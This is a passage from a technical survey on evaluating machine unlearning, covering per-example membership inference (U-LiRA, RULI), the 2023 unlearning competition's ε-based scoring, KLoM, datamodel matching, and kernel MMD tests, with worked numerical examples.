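A second, easier photograph of a truck illustrates what a shared cutoff misses. Its confidences follow N(6, 1) for models that never trained on it and N(8, 1) for models that unlearned it, so unlearning leaves the same shift of 2 on both photographs. Separate cutoffs at 1 and 7 give 84% accuracy on each. A shared cutoff at 7 keeps the 84% on the easy truck, but the hard one almost always counts as unseen, which is right half the time, so the average is 67%. A shared cutoff at 1 gives the same average because the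 easy truck almost always counts as unlearned, and one at 4 is close to guessing on both. With ten well-separated levels of difficulty, the best shared cutoff would reach only about 53%, and an evaluator might report that the method had left almost nothing behind.

Using a separate rule for each photograph also helps when unlearning overshoots on some photographs and undershoots on others. A shared confidence threshold can detect a shift in only one direction, but the two fitted curves allow for a shift in either direction.

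### U-LiRA on image classifiers

Repeating the five steps for each of thousands of photographs would take too much computation, so evaluators share shadow models across photographs. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so about 128 networks had trained on any given image and about 128 had not. For each of seven unlearning methods, they removed 40 forget sets separately from every network. Each forget set held 200 random images from the dog class. This produced 10,240 unlearned models per method, before they discarded failed runs. Half served as shadow models and half as targets.

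For each of the 5,000 dog photographs, they then selected 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never been trained on it. Some of the unlearned models started from the same trained network, so those 128 are not independent draws. Kurmanji and colleagues had used a similar design the year before, also with 256 networks and forget sets of 200 dogs, but attacked only five target models for each method. SCRUB with its rewinding step resisted that attack best.

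Without any unlearning, the population test and U-LiRA did about equally well, both with more than 78% accuracy. After unlearning with the two strongest methods, SCRUB and SPARSITY (which continues training on the retain set with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero), the population test's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the population test were right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right 58% to 62% of the time. The population test alone would therefore have suggested that little of the forget set remained.

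The comparison favoured the population test in two ways. Hayes and colleagues tried several population tests and kept the one that attacked best. They also fitted its rule to labelled outputs of the model under attack, whereas they had to fit U-LiRA's rules using other models. The advantage of separate rules for each example is therefore probably larger than in these figures.

The absolute accuracies are harder to generalize to other classifiers, because membership is easier to detect in overfitted models. The networks were trained on half the data without augmentation and reached only 73% test accuracy, well below what is usual for CIFAR-10. Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge that their own models, also trained without augmentation, overfitted more than a state-of-the-art classifier would.

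Hayes and colleagues also found that both tests rank the unlearning methods similarly, so a test that takes little compute might be enough to tell which of two methods is better. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) uses this finding to justify simple tests, since it only evaluates whether its add-ons improve existing methods. However, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the choice of membership test can change how unlearning methods rank. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how much information the best method left behind, which is what matters to the person who asked for deletion.

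### Who remains exposed

An average over 200 dogs can hide large differences between them. For each of the 5,000 photographs, Hayes and colleagues took 100 target models that had unlearned it and compared U-LiRA's predicted probability of membership before and after unlearning. Most methods lowered this probability for a large share of the photographs. Every method also raised it for some, so unlearning those photographs had made them easier to identify. When they repeated the experiment with SCRUB on two other classes, some photographs again remained clearly identifiable.

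One cause is that SCRUB uses a single stopping point for the whole forget set. It stops when average accuracy on the forget set is close to that on similar unseen images. By then, the model may still retain a clear trace of some photographs while doing worse on others than if it had never been trained on them. U-LiRA can exploit both kinds of error, even if neither is visible in the average.

A membership test's result can also vary by chance with the order of the training batches. Hayes and colleagues made 100 target models that had unlearned the same photograph and differed only in that order. U-LiRA's average probability of membership for the photograph was above 90%, but the test wrongly classified it as unseen in ten of the models. An evaluator who tested only one of those ten would have thought the photograph safe.

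Unlearning also weakened privacy for many people who had not requested deletion. After unlearning with SCRUB or SPARSITY, more than half of the retained photographs became easier to identify as training data. For NegGrad+, which raises the error on the forget set while continuing to train on the retain set, the share was nearly 70%. Hayes and colleagues think this may be expected, because many methods train further on the retain set and so overfit to it. They suggest adding differentially private noise to that extra training.

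These figures compare the unlearned model with the original. Retraining would also change how exposed the retained photographs are, since earlier privacy research found that protecting some examples can make others more vulnerable. Only a comparison with retrained models could show how much of the increase comes from the unlearning method.

Later papers have found similar harm. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) reports that approximate unlearning breached the privacy of retained examples in models trained without differential privacy. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) considers an attacker who can query both the original and the unlearned model and combines their outputs to identify retained data.

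### Fine-tuned language models

Training shadow models of a large language model would normally cost too much. Hayes and colleagues avoided this expense by testing only fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small dataset. They fine-tuned 20 copies of PaLM 2 S, a Google language model, on a set of 1,000 questions and answers, and another 20 copies on the same set plus 300 examples of their own. Of these examples, 100 were random strings, 100 revealed invented private facts such as someone's salary, and 100 gave false answers to ordinary questions. The copies trained on the added examples had memorised all 300.

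They then unlearned one group of 100 at a time, using either gradient ascent on that group or further training on the rest. For each example, they fitted one Gaussian to values from ten unlearned models and another to values from ten models that never had the additions. The other ten models of each kind were the targets. Ten values give only a rough fit, but the differences were large enough to show clearly. For the private facts and the false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher through ten epochs (passes over the data) of unlearning. The population test again made the same models look much safer.

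For the random strings, by contrast, the two distributions overlapped heavily after two epochs, and the attack did much worse. With more unlearning, the strings became less likely than in models that had never seen them, so the distributions separated again in the opposite order and the attack recovered completely. The same method on the same forget set could therefore look fairly successful or useless, depending on when it stopped.

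Hayes and colleagues tried to use this knowledge to defeat the attack. They computed each string's average log-probability under models that had never seen it, and stopped applying gradient ascent to a string once its log-probability fell below that average. Many strings' log-probabilities kept falling anyway, probably because unlearning the remaining strings made the model assign low probability to any random string. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. An unlearning method would apparently need a separate stopping point for each example, but the examples share one set of weights, so unlearning some continues to affect the others.

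### Unseen examples and retrained models

The image and language experiments made different comparisons, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. In the image experiment, every target was an unlearned model, and the attacker guessed whether it had unlearned a given photograph or never trained on it. In the language experiment, half of the targets had never trained on the additions, and the attacker guessed from the same 100 examples whether each model was unlearned or retrained.

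Suppose retrained classifiers give a photograph confidence scores that follow N(5, 1). An unlearning method makes the classifier less confident about everything, so its scores for this photograph follow N(3, 1) whether it unlearned the photograph or never trained on it. An attacker trying to distinguish forgotten photographs from unseen ones can only guess, but an attacker trying to distinguish unlearned classifiers from retrained ones is right 84% of the time. A membership test therefore poses little risk to the person in the photograph, but the developer cannot truthfully say that the classifier matches retraining.

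Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, build this distinction into a test called RULI, which gives each example two scores. The privacy score compares outputs after unlearning with outputs when the example was held out, and the efficacy score compares outputs after unlearning with those of retrained models. Both scores use the same shadow models, which reduces computation. They note that U-LiRA does not measure efficacy in this way. The privacy score depends on whether the held-out examples are a fair comparison group for the forgotten ones.

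RULI also changes which examples the evaluator attacks. Random forget sets consist mostly of ordinary examples that the model hardly memorised, so an attacker can learn little from them. Suppose an attacker is right about half of 190 such photographs and 95% of ten others. The overall accuracy would be only 52%, which would hide the serious risk to the people in those ten photographs.

Naderloui and colleagues therefore aim the test at vulnerable examples and report how many of them an attacker would identify at a false positive rate of 1%. When they applied the same selection to U-LiRA, it was more accurate than previously reported, even against strong unlearning methods. RULI also needs far fewer shadow models than U-LiRA because it only has to cover the chosen examples.

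Results for chosen examples show how badly a method can fail, but they overstate the risk to a typical person. These results are appropriate if the developer promises deletion to everyone who asks. Comparing them with another method's average over random examples would be unfair, because the choice of examples alone could explain the difference.

### When the attack fails

A method can pass the comparison with unseen examples by ruining the model. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of an unlearning method that returns a model with the same margin, say 7, for every image. The margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class. All the unlearned shadow models also have a margin of 7, so U-LiRA classifies every image as unlearned. It is right about all the forgotten images and wrong about all the unseen ones, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as for perfect unlearning.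 A classifier that gives every class the same probability would pass for the same reason.

Hayes and colleagues' published algorithm takes its held-out confidences from retrained models, but their CIFAR-10 experiment took them from models that had unlearned other photographs. This version is open to the same trick. If unlearning reduces every model to guessing, the two Gaussians coincide and the test cannot distinguish them.

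This happened when Georgiev and colleagues ran gradient ascent with too high a learning rate. U-LiRA's accuracy fell to nearly 50%, but the model's accuracy on validation images also fell by about 20 percentage points. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting the model's ordinary accuracy beside the attack's result, and Hayes and colleagues discarded models that failed the unlearning method's own criteria for success. Comparing unlearned models with retrained ones addresses the problem directly. RULI's efficacy score does this, as does KLoM, a distance between margins that Georgiev and colleagues use.

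An attack can also fail because its assumptions are wrong. Suppose a classifier's confidence in a forgotten photograph is always either −1 or +1, with equal probability. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so the fitted Gaussian is N(0, 1). If the confidences for the unseen case follow N(0, 1), the two fitted curves are identical and U-LiRA does no better than chance, even though the raw values are easy to tell apart. In a simulation of this kind by Hayes and colleagues, U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, and a test that assumed no particular shape for the curves was right nearly 80% of the time. For one real CIFAR-10 photograph, the figures were 50.1% and 55.6%. Hayes and colleagues add that anyone could easily give a model's outputs such a two-peaked shape, even without retraining the model.

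In *SMI*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that failed membership inference does not imply forgetting. Many tests learn to separate training examples from unseen ones, and forgotten examples may resemble neither. Sun and colleagues derive an upper limit on such a test's error that grows with the mismatch between the examples it learned from and the forgotten ones. They conclude that the bias is unavoidable. Their derivation supports a weaker claim, because an upper limit shows only how large the error could be. Part of the objection also doesn't apply to U-LiRA, because it learns from examples that shadow models have unlearned.

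A failed attack is evidence that the unlearned model matches the retrained one only to the extent that the attack would have detected a difference if there were one. The evaluator has to show this separately, for instance by running the attack on a model that has not unlearned anything.

### Cheaper tests

U-LiRA remains the usual benchmark. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls it the strongest per-example attack for unlearning to date and uses 128 base models to fit the curves and another 128 as targets. Outside unlearning, *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes the original LiRA as the main benchmark for shadow-model attacks. Most recent work tries to get similar results with less training.

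Evaluators can reduce computation by training fewer shadow models and getting more information from each. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) summarises two attacks that do this. RMIA compares the example under test with many others from the same population, which makes up for having few shadow models, and according to the summary it is about as powerful as LiRA. The other attack trains shadow models to imitate the model under test more closely, though training them is still the largest part of the computation. An evaluator can also skip the models that trained on the example and fit only the held-out curve. In the 2025 audit of approximate unlearning mentioned above, this "offline" form of LiRA required less computation but detected fewer exposed examples than the full version.

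Sun and colleagues use no shadow models. They take the features a network computes internally for known training examples, unseen examples and the forget set, and estimate which mixture of the first two groups best matches the third. As a simplified example, suppose a feature averages 10 on training examples, 2 on unseen ones and 4 on the forget set. A mixture that is 75% unseen averages 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, so the estimate is 75% unseen. The more accurate of the method's two versions took about 4 seconds once the features were available, while training a single shadow model took 41 minutes.

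On a ResNet-18 that had unlearned a random 5% of CIFAR-100, the estimate was 76% for SCRUB and 63% for further training on the retain set. A retrained model scored 90%, so the reference for these figures is 90% rather than 100%. In these tests, the method needed about 200 forgotten examples to give stable results. It also produces one number for the whole forget set, so it lacks the main advantage of a per-example test, which is showing which people are still exposed.

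Some evaluators save compute by running U-LiRA on very few models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses three shadow models that unlearned a class and three retrained without it. With three values from a Gaussian, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. With 128 independent values, the estimate is usually within about 15% of the true value. The likelihood ratio depends heavily on the estimated standard deviation, so an accuracy near 50% from three models is much weaker evidence than the same accuracy from 128.

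Population tests are also still in use. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) trains one shadow model and one logistic regression for all examples. The regression's inputs are the loss, the highest class probability, the entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) and the gap between the top two classes. More inputs may make the test more accurate, but none of them shows how a model that never saw a given photograph would score it.

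## Experiments comparing many unlearned models with many retrained ones

The membership tests above mostly compare forgotten photographs with photographs a model never saw. To test whether unlearning gives the same result as retraining, an evaluator can instead produce many unlearned models and many retrained ones, run them all on the same images and compare the outputs. Some researchers use the outputs for each image to estimate ε, others measure a distance between the two output distributions, and others apply a statistical test to several outputs at once.

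### How the competition scored forgetting

Triantafillou and colleagues estimated ε for each example in the age-prediction competition they ran in 2023. The original model was a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups. The forget set was about 2% of the training images and contained either all of a person's images or none. The 1,121 teams submitted unlearning programs without seeing the data, the models or the details of the attack, so they could not easily tailor a program to the attack. The organisers ran each program 512 times, always from the same original model to save computation, and compared the results with 512 retrained models.

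For each photograph in the forget set, they recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group, using the same logit scaling as U-LiRA. This gave two lists per photograph, one from unlearned models and one from retrained models. They tried many simple attacks on the lists. A single-threshold attack assigns every model above a cutoff to the group with the higher median. A double-threshold attack assigns every model between two cutoffs to the group whose values are more tightly bunched.

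Double thresholds can reveal differences that single thresholds don't. Suppose half of the unlearned models have confidences in one narrow band, and the other half behave like retrained models. If 4% of retrained models fall in that band, then 52% of unlearned models do, so ε is at least log(0.52/0.04), or about 2.6. If the band is in the middle of the retrained models' range, no single threshold gives an estimate above log 2, or about 0.7.

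The theorem on error rates converts each attack's mistakes into an estimate of ε:

ε = max{ log((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

The organisers kept the largest estimate from all the attacks, because good unlearning has to withstand the strongest one.

Suppose an evaluation for one photograph uses 1,000 unlearned models and 1,000 retrained ones, with δ = 0 for simplicity. One cutoff mislabels 100 retrained models as unlearned and 400 unlearned models as retrained. The two logarithms are log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 and log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79, so this attack gives the larger value, 1.79. A stricter cutoff mislabels only 10 retrained models but 820 unlearned ones, which gives log(0.18/0.01) = 2.89. If no other attack gives a higher value, the estimate for this photograph is 2.89.

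The photograph's score is then 2/2ⁿ points, where n is ε divided by 0.5 and rounded down. Here 2.89/0.5 is 5.78, so n is 5 and the score is 2/32, or 0.0625. The bin number n starts at 0 in the printed formula but at 1 in the accompanying text, and the paper's appendix does not resolve the discrepancy. Starting at 1 would halve every photograph's score, so this one would be 0.031 and the highest possible score would be 1 instead of 2. The ranking of methods would stay the same, but scores from programs that number the bins differently are not directly comparable.

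The forgetting score is the average number of points over the forget set. If three other photographs have estimates of 0.3, 0.7 and 5.1, they receive 2, 1 and 0.002 points, and the average of all four is 0.77. To account for damage to the model, the organisers multiplied this average by the ratio of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy on the retain set, and by the same ratio on test images. If the unlearned models have accuracies of 96% on the retain set and 94% on test images, and the retrained models have 98% and 96%, the final score is about 0.73.

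If an attack makes no mistakes, ε is infinite and the photograph scores zero. The organisers discarded any attack with only one error rate of zero, because they assumed that the zero came from having too few models. Every finite estimate therefore comes from an attack that made at least one mistake of each kind. With 512 models on each side, such an estimate cannot exceed log 511, or about 6.2.

Averaging the points makes the score much more sensitive to changes in ε for photographs that a method has almost forgotten than for those it leaves badly exposed. In the example, lowering ε from 0.7 to 0.4 on one photograph would raise the average by 0.25. Lowering it from 5.1 to 3.1 on another would raise the average by less than 0.01, although the person in it gains far more protection. Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the largest ε in the forget set instead, but they worried that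 it would be too pessimistic, and it hardly separated the methods because many were about equally bad in the worst case. The full list of estimates is more informative for someone concerned about the worst case. For example, Forget, one of the top entries, left very few photographs with an ε above 4, while other top entries left more.

The attacks also had a slight advantage because the organisers chose the best threshold and measured its errors on the same models. When they measured errors on a separate set of models, the forgetting scores rose somewhat, but the ranking of methods did not change.

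### The competition's results and the accuracy gap

After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the top eight entries with five published methods, including SCRUB and SalUn. They could not reproduce the remaining entry. This time they used 1,024 unlearned models and 1,024 retrained ones, and started each unlearning run from a separate original model. Several entries beat the published methods on both the forgetting score and the final score.

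Most of the entries first erase information and then repair the damage. Sebastian, the entry with the best forgetting score, resets the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitudes and then trains on the retain set. Its score also fell the most when the organisers adjusted for accuracy, which is unsurprising for a method that keeps so little of the original model.

The entrants had an advantage over the published methods because they had spent weeks improving their programs against this score. To compensate, Triantafillou and colleagues tuned the published methods on the same score. They also tested the entries and the published methods on a second dataset, of handwritten characters, with little or no further tuning. Only some entries still beat the published methods there, and for one of the top three they found no settings that worked well. The competition is therefore clearer evidence of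 progress on this task than of progress in general.

Some photographs had high estimates of ε under all twelve methods examined, and others had low estimates under all twelve. But the photographs that were hardest to forget often differed between Sebastian and Forget, the two entries with the best forgetting scores. An evaluator therefore could not rely on a list of hard examples from one method to find the people whom another method leaves exposed.

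The organisers also compared their score with the most common measure in the literature, the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. Retrained models labelled 85.6% of the forget set correctly. Simple fine-tuning on the retain set left accuracy at 93.6%, a gap of 8 points, and had the lowest forgetting score, so it did badly on both measures. Among the other methods, several had similar gaps but very different forgetting scores, so Triantafillou and colleagues concluded that the gap is a poor proxy for the match their definition requires.

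The gap compares two averages, so differences on individual photographs can cancel out. Suppose retrained models label one photograph correctly in 90% of runs and another in 50%, while unlearned models label the first correctly in 50% of runs and the second in 90%. Both groups average 70%, so the gap is zero. But a tester who labels a model "unlearned" whenever it gets the first photograph wrong has a false positive rate of 10% and misses half of the unlearned models. This gives an ε of log(0.5/0.1), or 1.6.

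The target of 85.6% was also well below the original model's 96.4% accuracy on test images. The forget set contained every image of each person in it and covered only two of the ten age groups, so it was not a random sample. If test accuracy had been the target, the fine-tuned model would have appeared to forget too much, when it had forgotten too little.

### KL divergence of margins

Georgiev and colleagues skip the attack and measure a distance between the two distributions for each image. Their measure, KLoM, uses the margins described earlier. For a given image, let P be the distribution of margins among retrained models and Q the distribution among unlearned ones. KLoM is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q:

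D(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) · log(P(m)/Q(m)),

where the sum runs over the possible margins m. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If both are bell curves with variance 1, it equals half the squared distance between their means, so a shift of 0.5 gives 0.125 and a shift of 2 gives 2.

The order of the two distributions matters, because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) are usually different. Suppose every margin is either high or low. If retrained models produce each half the time and unlearned models are always high, KLoM is infinite, because unlearned models never produce the low margins that are common after retraining. If instead retrained models are always high and unlearned models are high half the time, KLoM is only log 2, or 0.69, even though anyone who sees a low margin can tell that the model was unlearned rather than retrained. A modest KLoM therefore doesn't rule out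 outputs that only an unlearned model would produce. Georgiev and colleagues chose KLoM partly because it is easy to estimate, and note that a related measure, the Rényi divergence, can be converted into an (ε, δ) bound.

They compute KLoM separately for images in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set, and report the 95th percentile for each. A 95th percentile of 2 means that 95% of the images score 2 or less. With a forget set of 100 photographs, an unlearned model could fail severely on up to five of them without affecting this figure. Measuring the other two sets can reveal harm that the competition's score would miss. Outside the forget set, that score uses only average accuracy, so a method could change the outputs for thousands of retained images without losing points, as long as the number of correct answers stayed the same.

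Georgiev and colleagues used KLoM to test a new unlearning method. Methods that raise the error on forgotten images lack the right stopping point for each image. To find out how much this matters, the researchers first supplied the missing information by fine-tuning the original model to reproduce a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. With less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, this brought the unlearned models close to the retrained ones on all three sets of images. Training from scratch needed more than 60% of the full computation to come as close on the forget set.

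This procedure, called oracle matching, is useless in practice because it needs a retrained model. Their practical version, datamodel matching, predicts the retrained model's outputs. A datamodel is a formula that estimates a model's output on one image by adding up a weight for each example in the training data. To find the weights, researchers train many models on random parts of the data and fit the formula to their outputs. Removing the forget set then changes the prediction by simple subtraction:

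target output = original model's output − sum of the forget examples' weights

For example, if the original model's margin on a photograph of a truck is 6 and the weights of the 100 deleted photographs add up to 2.5, the target is 3.5. The developer computes such targets for the forget set and some retained images, then fine-tunes the model until its outputs are close to them.

The weights have to include the effects of forgotten examples on one another. When Georgiev and colleagues used only each example's effect on its own output, the predictions remained good for random forget sets but became worse for sets of related images. This makes sense because a model retrained without one photograph of an unusual truck can still learn from a similar one, unless the developer deletes both.

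"Attribute-to-Delete: Machine Unlearning via Datamodel Matching" compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones on CIFAR-10 and on a 17-class subset of ImageNet. The paper's method, datamodel matching, came close to full retraining and clearly beat earlier gradient-based methods, several of which often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged. The remaining mismatch was largest on some retained images, perhaps because fine-tuning undid part of the original model's overfitting to them.

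However, the reported computation leaves out fitting the datamodels, which the researchers treat as a one-time step shared across many deletion requests. Fitting them required training between 1,000 and 40,000 models in the experiments, so a developer with a single request would do far better to retrain. The researchers also tried TRAK, an approximation that needs about a thousandth of the computation. It matched retraining less well but still beat the earlier methods. Even the most efficient techniques of this kind need at least about as much computation as training the original model, so the computation saved depends on how many requests follow. The experiments removed only one forget set from each model, and a long series of requests might make the datamodels less accurate.

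The method also fits a model's outputs, which are what KLoM measures, so the good results don't show that the weights match too.

### Gradient ascent measured with KLoM

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, used KLoM to test methods that deliberately raise the error on the forget set. They compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones, using nine CIFAR-10 forget sets from Georgiev and colleagues. For each forget set, they tried 35 combinations of learning rate and training length for plain gradient ascent, and 48 combinations of settings for ascent alternated with descent on the retain set. They published the results for every combination, not only the best.

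Most runs either barely changed the original model or broke it. Results depended heavily on which images were removed. For images with an especially strong influence on the model's predictions, no combination showed any sign of unlearning. On another group of influential images, some runs that alternated gradient ascent and descent improved the match with retrained models without breaking the model. But these runs took about a quarter as much computation as full retraining, even though they removed only 0.2% of the data.

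Plain gradient ascent did seem to work on one easy forget set of ten random images, where a few runs came close to the retrained models and kept the rest of the model intact. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because finding those runs requires comparing all the candidates with 100 retrained models and then picking the best. A developer who has not retrained would not know which learning rate to choose or when to stop. The same problem can affect any paper that tries many settings and reports the best one. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the settings before the final comparison.

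They also measured the distance between the original and retrained models, which shows how much an unlearning method has to change. When they removed 10% of the training data from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the 95th percentile of this distance was 1.79 on the forget set, 1.65 on the retain set and 1.71 on validation images. The original model was thus about as close to the retrained ones on the deleted digits as on the others, so a method that did nothing would look successful. MNIST contains many near-duplicates, so deleting some digits removes little information that isn't also in the remaining ones. When they removed 0.02% of Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the 95th percentile was 4.13 on the forget set, 1.87 on the retain set and 2.76 on validation images, which makes the effect of unlearning easier to detect. They recommend making this comparison in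 any unlearning experiment.

They argue that the failures occur because the forget and retain sets are statistically related, so a method that makes a model worse on some trucks tends to make it worse on all trucks. They prove that this relationship can push a model away from the retrained solution in simple forms of logistic regression, but the proofs do not cover deep networks.

### Kernel tests

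The competition's score and KLoM both reduce each model to one number per image and examine one image at a time. Ribero and colleagues instead represent each model by a list of ten numbers and compare whole lists. Their tests use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two lists are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant γ sets how quickly the similarity falls.

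The best-known kernel statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Its square equals the average similarity between two unlearned models, plus the average similarity between two retrained models, minus twice the average similarity between an unlearned and a retrained model. If the two groups have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

With a limited number of models, the statistic differs slightly from zero even when the two distributions are identical. To allow for this, the evaluator pools the models, splits them randomly into two groups and recomputes the statistic, repeating this many times. If the original value is larger than 95% of the recomputed ones, the test rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal. When they are equal, the test wrongly rejects this hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

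Ribero and colleagues also built a test that tolerates small differences. It uses the hockey-stick divergence, which is the largest value, over all sets R, of

Pr[unlearned ∈ R] − e^ε · Pr[retrained ∈ R].

If 5% of unlearned models and 3% of retrained ones fall in some set, then at ε = 0.1 this difference is 0.05 − 1.105 × 0.03, or about 0.017. Any value above zero means the method does not achieve (ε, 0)-unlearning for that ε. The divergence is computed in both directions because the definition has two inequalities. The shuffling argument guarantees the 5% false alarm rate only when the two distributions are exactly equal, so it does not cover the small differences that the definition allows at ε = 0.1.

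In the unlearning experiment, they trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs with batches of 128 images, and removed ten random images. They tried simplified versions of four unlearning methods:

- fine-tuning on the retain set
- pruning the units that respond most strongly to the forget set
- selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set
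- training on the forget set with random labels, then fine-tuning on the retain set

They also retrained from scratch on the retain set with two altered versions of the recipe, one with 5 epochs instead of 10 and the other with batches of 256 images instead of 128. Neither kind of model was trained on the ten deleted images. For each procedure they made 5,000 models and ran every test ten times, with 500 fresh models each time. The table gives the number of rejections out of ten runs. The last column is for a different test, which compares the unlearned models with both retrained and original ones.

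| Procedure | Differs from retraining (MMD) | Differs by more than ε = 0.1 | Closer to the original than to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pruning | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| SSD | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Random labels | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining, 5 epochs | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Retraining, batches of 256 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The MMD test rejected everything, including both kinds of retrained model. When a difference of ε = 0.1 was allowed, the test still rejected the models retrained for 5 epochs every time and those retrained with larger batches four times in ten, but it rejected pruning and SSD only once each. Ranking procedures by these results would put pruning ahead of a model that had never been trained on the deleted images.

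One likely reason is that ten images are a tiny part of the training data. Removing them changes the network much less than halving the training time does. A method that hardly alters the original model can therefore stay close to the retrained ones without forgetting anything. The published results do not include the original model without unlearning, which would have shown how large a difference the tests had to detect.

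These rejections are correct under the (ε, δ) definition when the reference is one particular recipe. Ribero and colleagues suggest that a better test might check whether the unlearned models match those from any recipe applied to the retain set alone, but how to construct such a test is an open problem. The test would also have to exclude recipes that produce useless models. For now, evaluators should report the reference's number of epochs, batch size and other training settings, because changing any of them may change the result.

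A test can also miss a real difference. The KALE statistic never detected a difference for pruning, SSD, random labels or retraining with larger batches, although the other statistics did in all ten repetitions. Ribero and colleagues suspect that ten numbers per model were too many for KALE. If they had used only KALE, three of the four unlearning methods would have appeared to achieve exact unlearning.

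### Testing for relative closeness

Ribero and colleagues propose a relative test that compares the MMD between unlearned and retrained models with the MMD between unlearned and original models. The null hypothesis is that the unlearned models are at least as close to the retrained models as to the original ones. The test rejects this hypothesis if the first MMD exceeds the second by more than chance would explain.

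In the last column of the table, both kinds of retrained model now pass every time, as they should. Fine-tuning, pruning and SSD fail every time, and random labels pass. Ribero and colleagues did not try to optimise the four methods, so these results are weak evidence of how well a careful implementation would do. But they show that the relative test can give the opposite result from the test at ε = 0.1, which pruning and SSD nearly always passed.

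Using the relative test means giving up a limit on how much information remains. The result is also less useful to someone who wants a privacy guarantee, because it gives no ε that bounds how well an attacker could do.

The test also differs in treating unlearning as successful unless there is evidence against it, so a method can pass because the evaluator trained too few models. A method can also pass if the original and retrained models are so similar that the two distances are almost equal, as might happen on MNIST. Running the test on the original model first would show whether the test can detect a complete failure to forget.

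A method might even pass the relative test by ruining the model. Suppose the unlearned models are so far from both the retrained and the original models that their similarity to each group is practically zero. Subtracting their squared distance to the original models from their squared distance to the retrained models cancels the unlearned models' similarity to one another and leaves the average similarity among retrained models minus the average similarity among original models. If the original models agree more closely with one another, which is plausible for images they all trained on, this difference is negative and the ruined models count as closer to retraining. The test therefore needs a separate check of ordinary accuracy.

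### Rare failures and patterns across images

The three approaches can give very different results for a method that fails only occasionally. Suppose one unlearning run in 100 leaves the model far more confident about a photograph than any retrained model is, while the other 99 match retraining exactly. Among 1,000 unlearned models, about ten will have this failure. If the cutoff is set just below the most confident retrained model, those ten fall above it, along with about one other unlearned model and one retrained model, so the competition's method estimates ε at about log 11, or 2.4. The score for the photograph is then 0.125 points out of a possible 2. KLoM is only −log 0.99, or 0.01, because it averages over retrained models, whose outputs are all almost as common among unlearned models. The squared MMD is at most 0.0002, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 500 models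 on each side.

The kernel test is better at detecting patterns that involve several images. In the earlier example of two difficult photographs, retrained classifiers always get exactly one right, while unlearned classifiers get both right or both wrong. If the competition's ε and KLoM used only right and wrong answers, both would be zero for each photograph. Suppose the kernel test represents a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, with γ = 1. Two models from the same group then have an average similarity of (1 + e⁻²)/2, or 0.57, and two from different groups always have a similarity of e⁻¹, or 0.37. The squared MMD is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37, or about 0.40, which a test with 500 models would detect easily.

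Such patterns could arise naturally, because one unlearning run affects the whole forget set at once. For example, half of the runs might stop slightly early and leave the confidence for all 100 forgotten photographs 0.5 too high, while the other half stop late and leave it 0.5 too low. If each photograph's confidence has variance 1 among the unlearned models and also among the retrained ones, the two distributions for any single photograph look almost identical. But if retrained models' confidences vary independently from one photograph to the next, their average over the 100 photographs has a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the average for every unlearned model is about 0.5 too high or too low. An attacker who knows the forget set could use this average to identify nearly all the unlearned models. Confidences in real retrained models are probably correlated, which would make the contrast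 smaller.

Kernel tests do not scale easily to such cases. In an experiment on artificial data, all of Ribero and colleagues' tests had less power in two dimensions than in one, and a forget set of 100 photographs gives at least 100 numbers per model. A rejection also doesn't identify the photographs responsible, whereas the competition's method and KLoM give a separate result for each one. Computing each model's average confidence over the forget set, and applying the competition's thresholds to that average as well, would catch the pattern in the last example. This needs no additional models, but it detects only patterns that change the average.

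## Repeated-training experiments on how far retrained models differ

A gap between an unlearned model and a retrained one is hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows how much retrained models usually differ from each other. To measure this spread, the evaluator needs to repeat the retraining with new seeds. The evaluator also needs to measure the spread among unlearned models, varying both the training seed and the unlearning seed.

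Lanyon and colleagues measured both effects on image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 networks with 75 training seeds and ran each unlearning method with ten unlearning seeds on every trained network, which gave 750 unlearned models per method for each forget set. They used CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, a version that merges the hundred classes into 20 broader ones. In two of their three tasks, the methods had to remove a whole class from one of these datasets. In the third, they had to remove one narrow class but keep the rest of the broad class it belonged to, as in removing maples but keeping other trees. Each task had five forget classes, so there were 15 forget sets.

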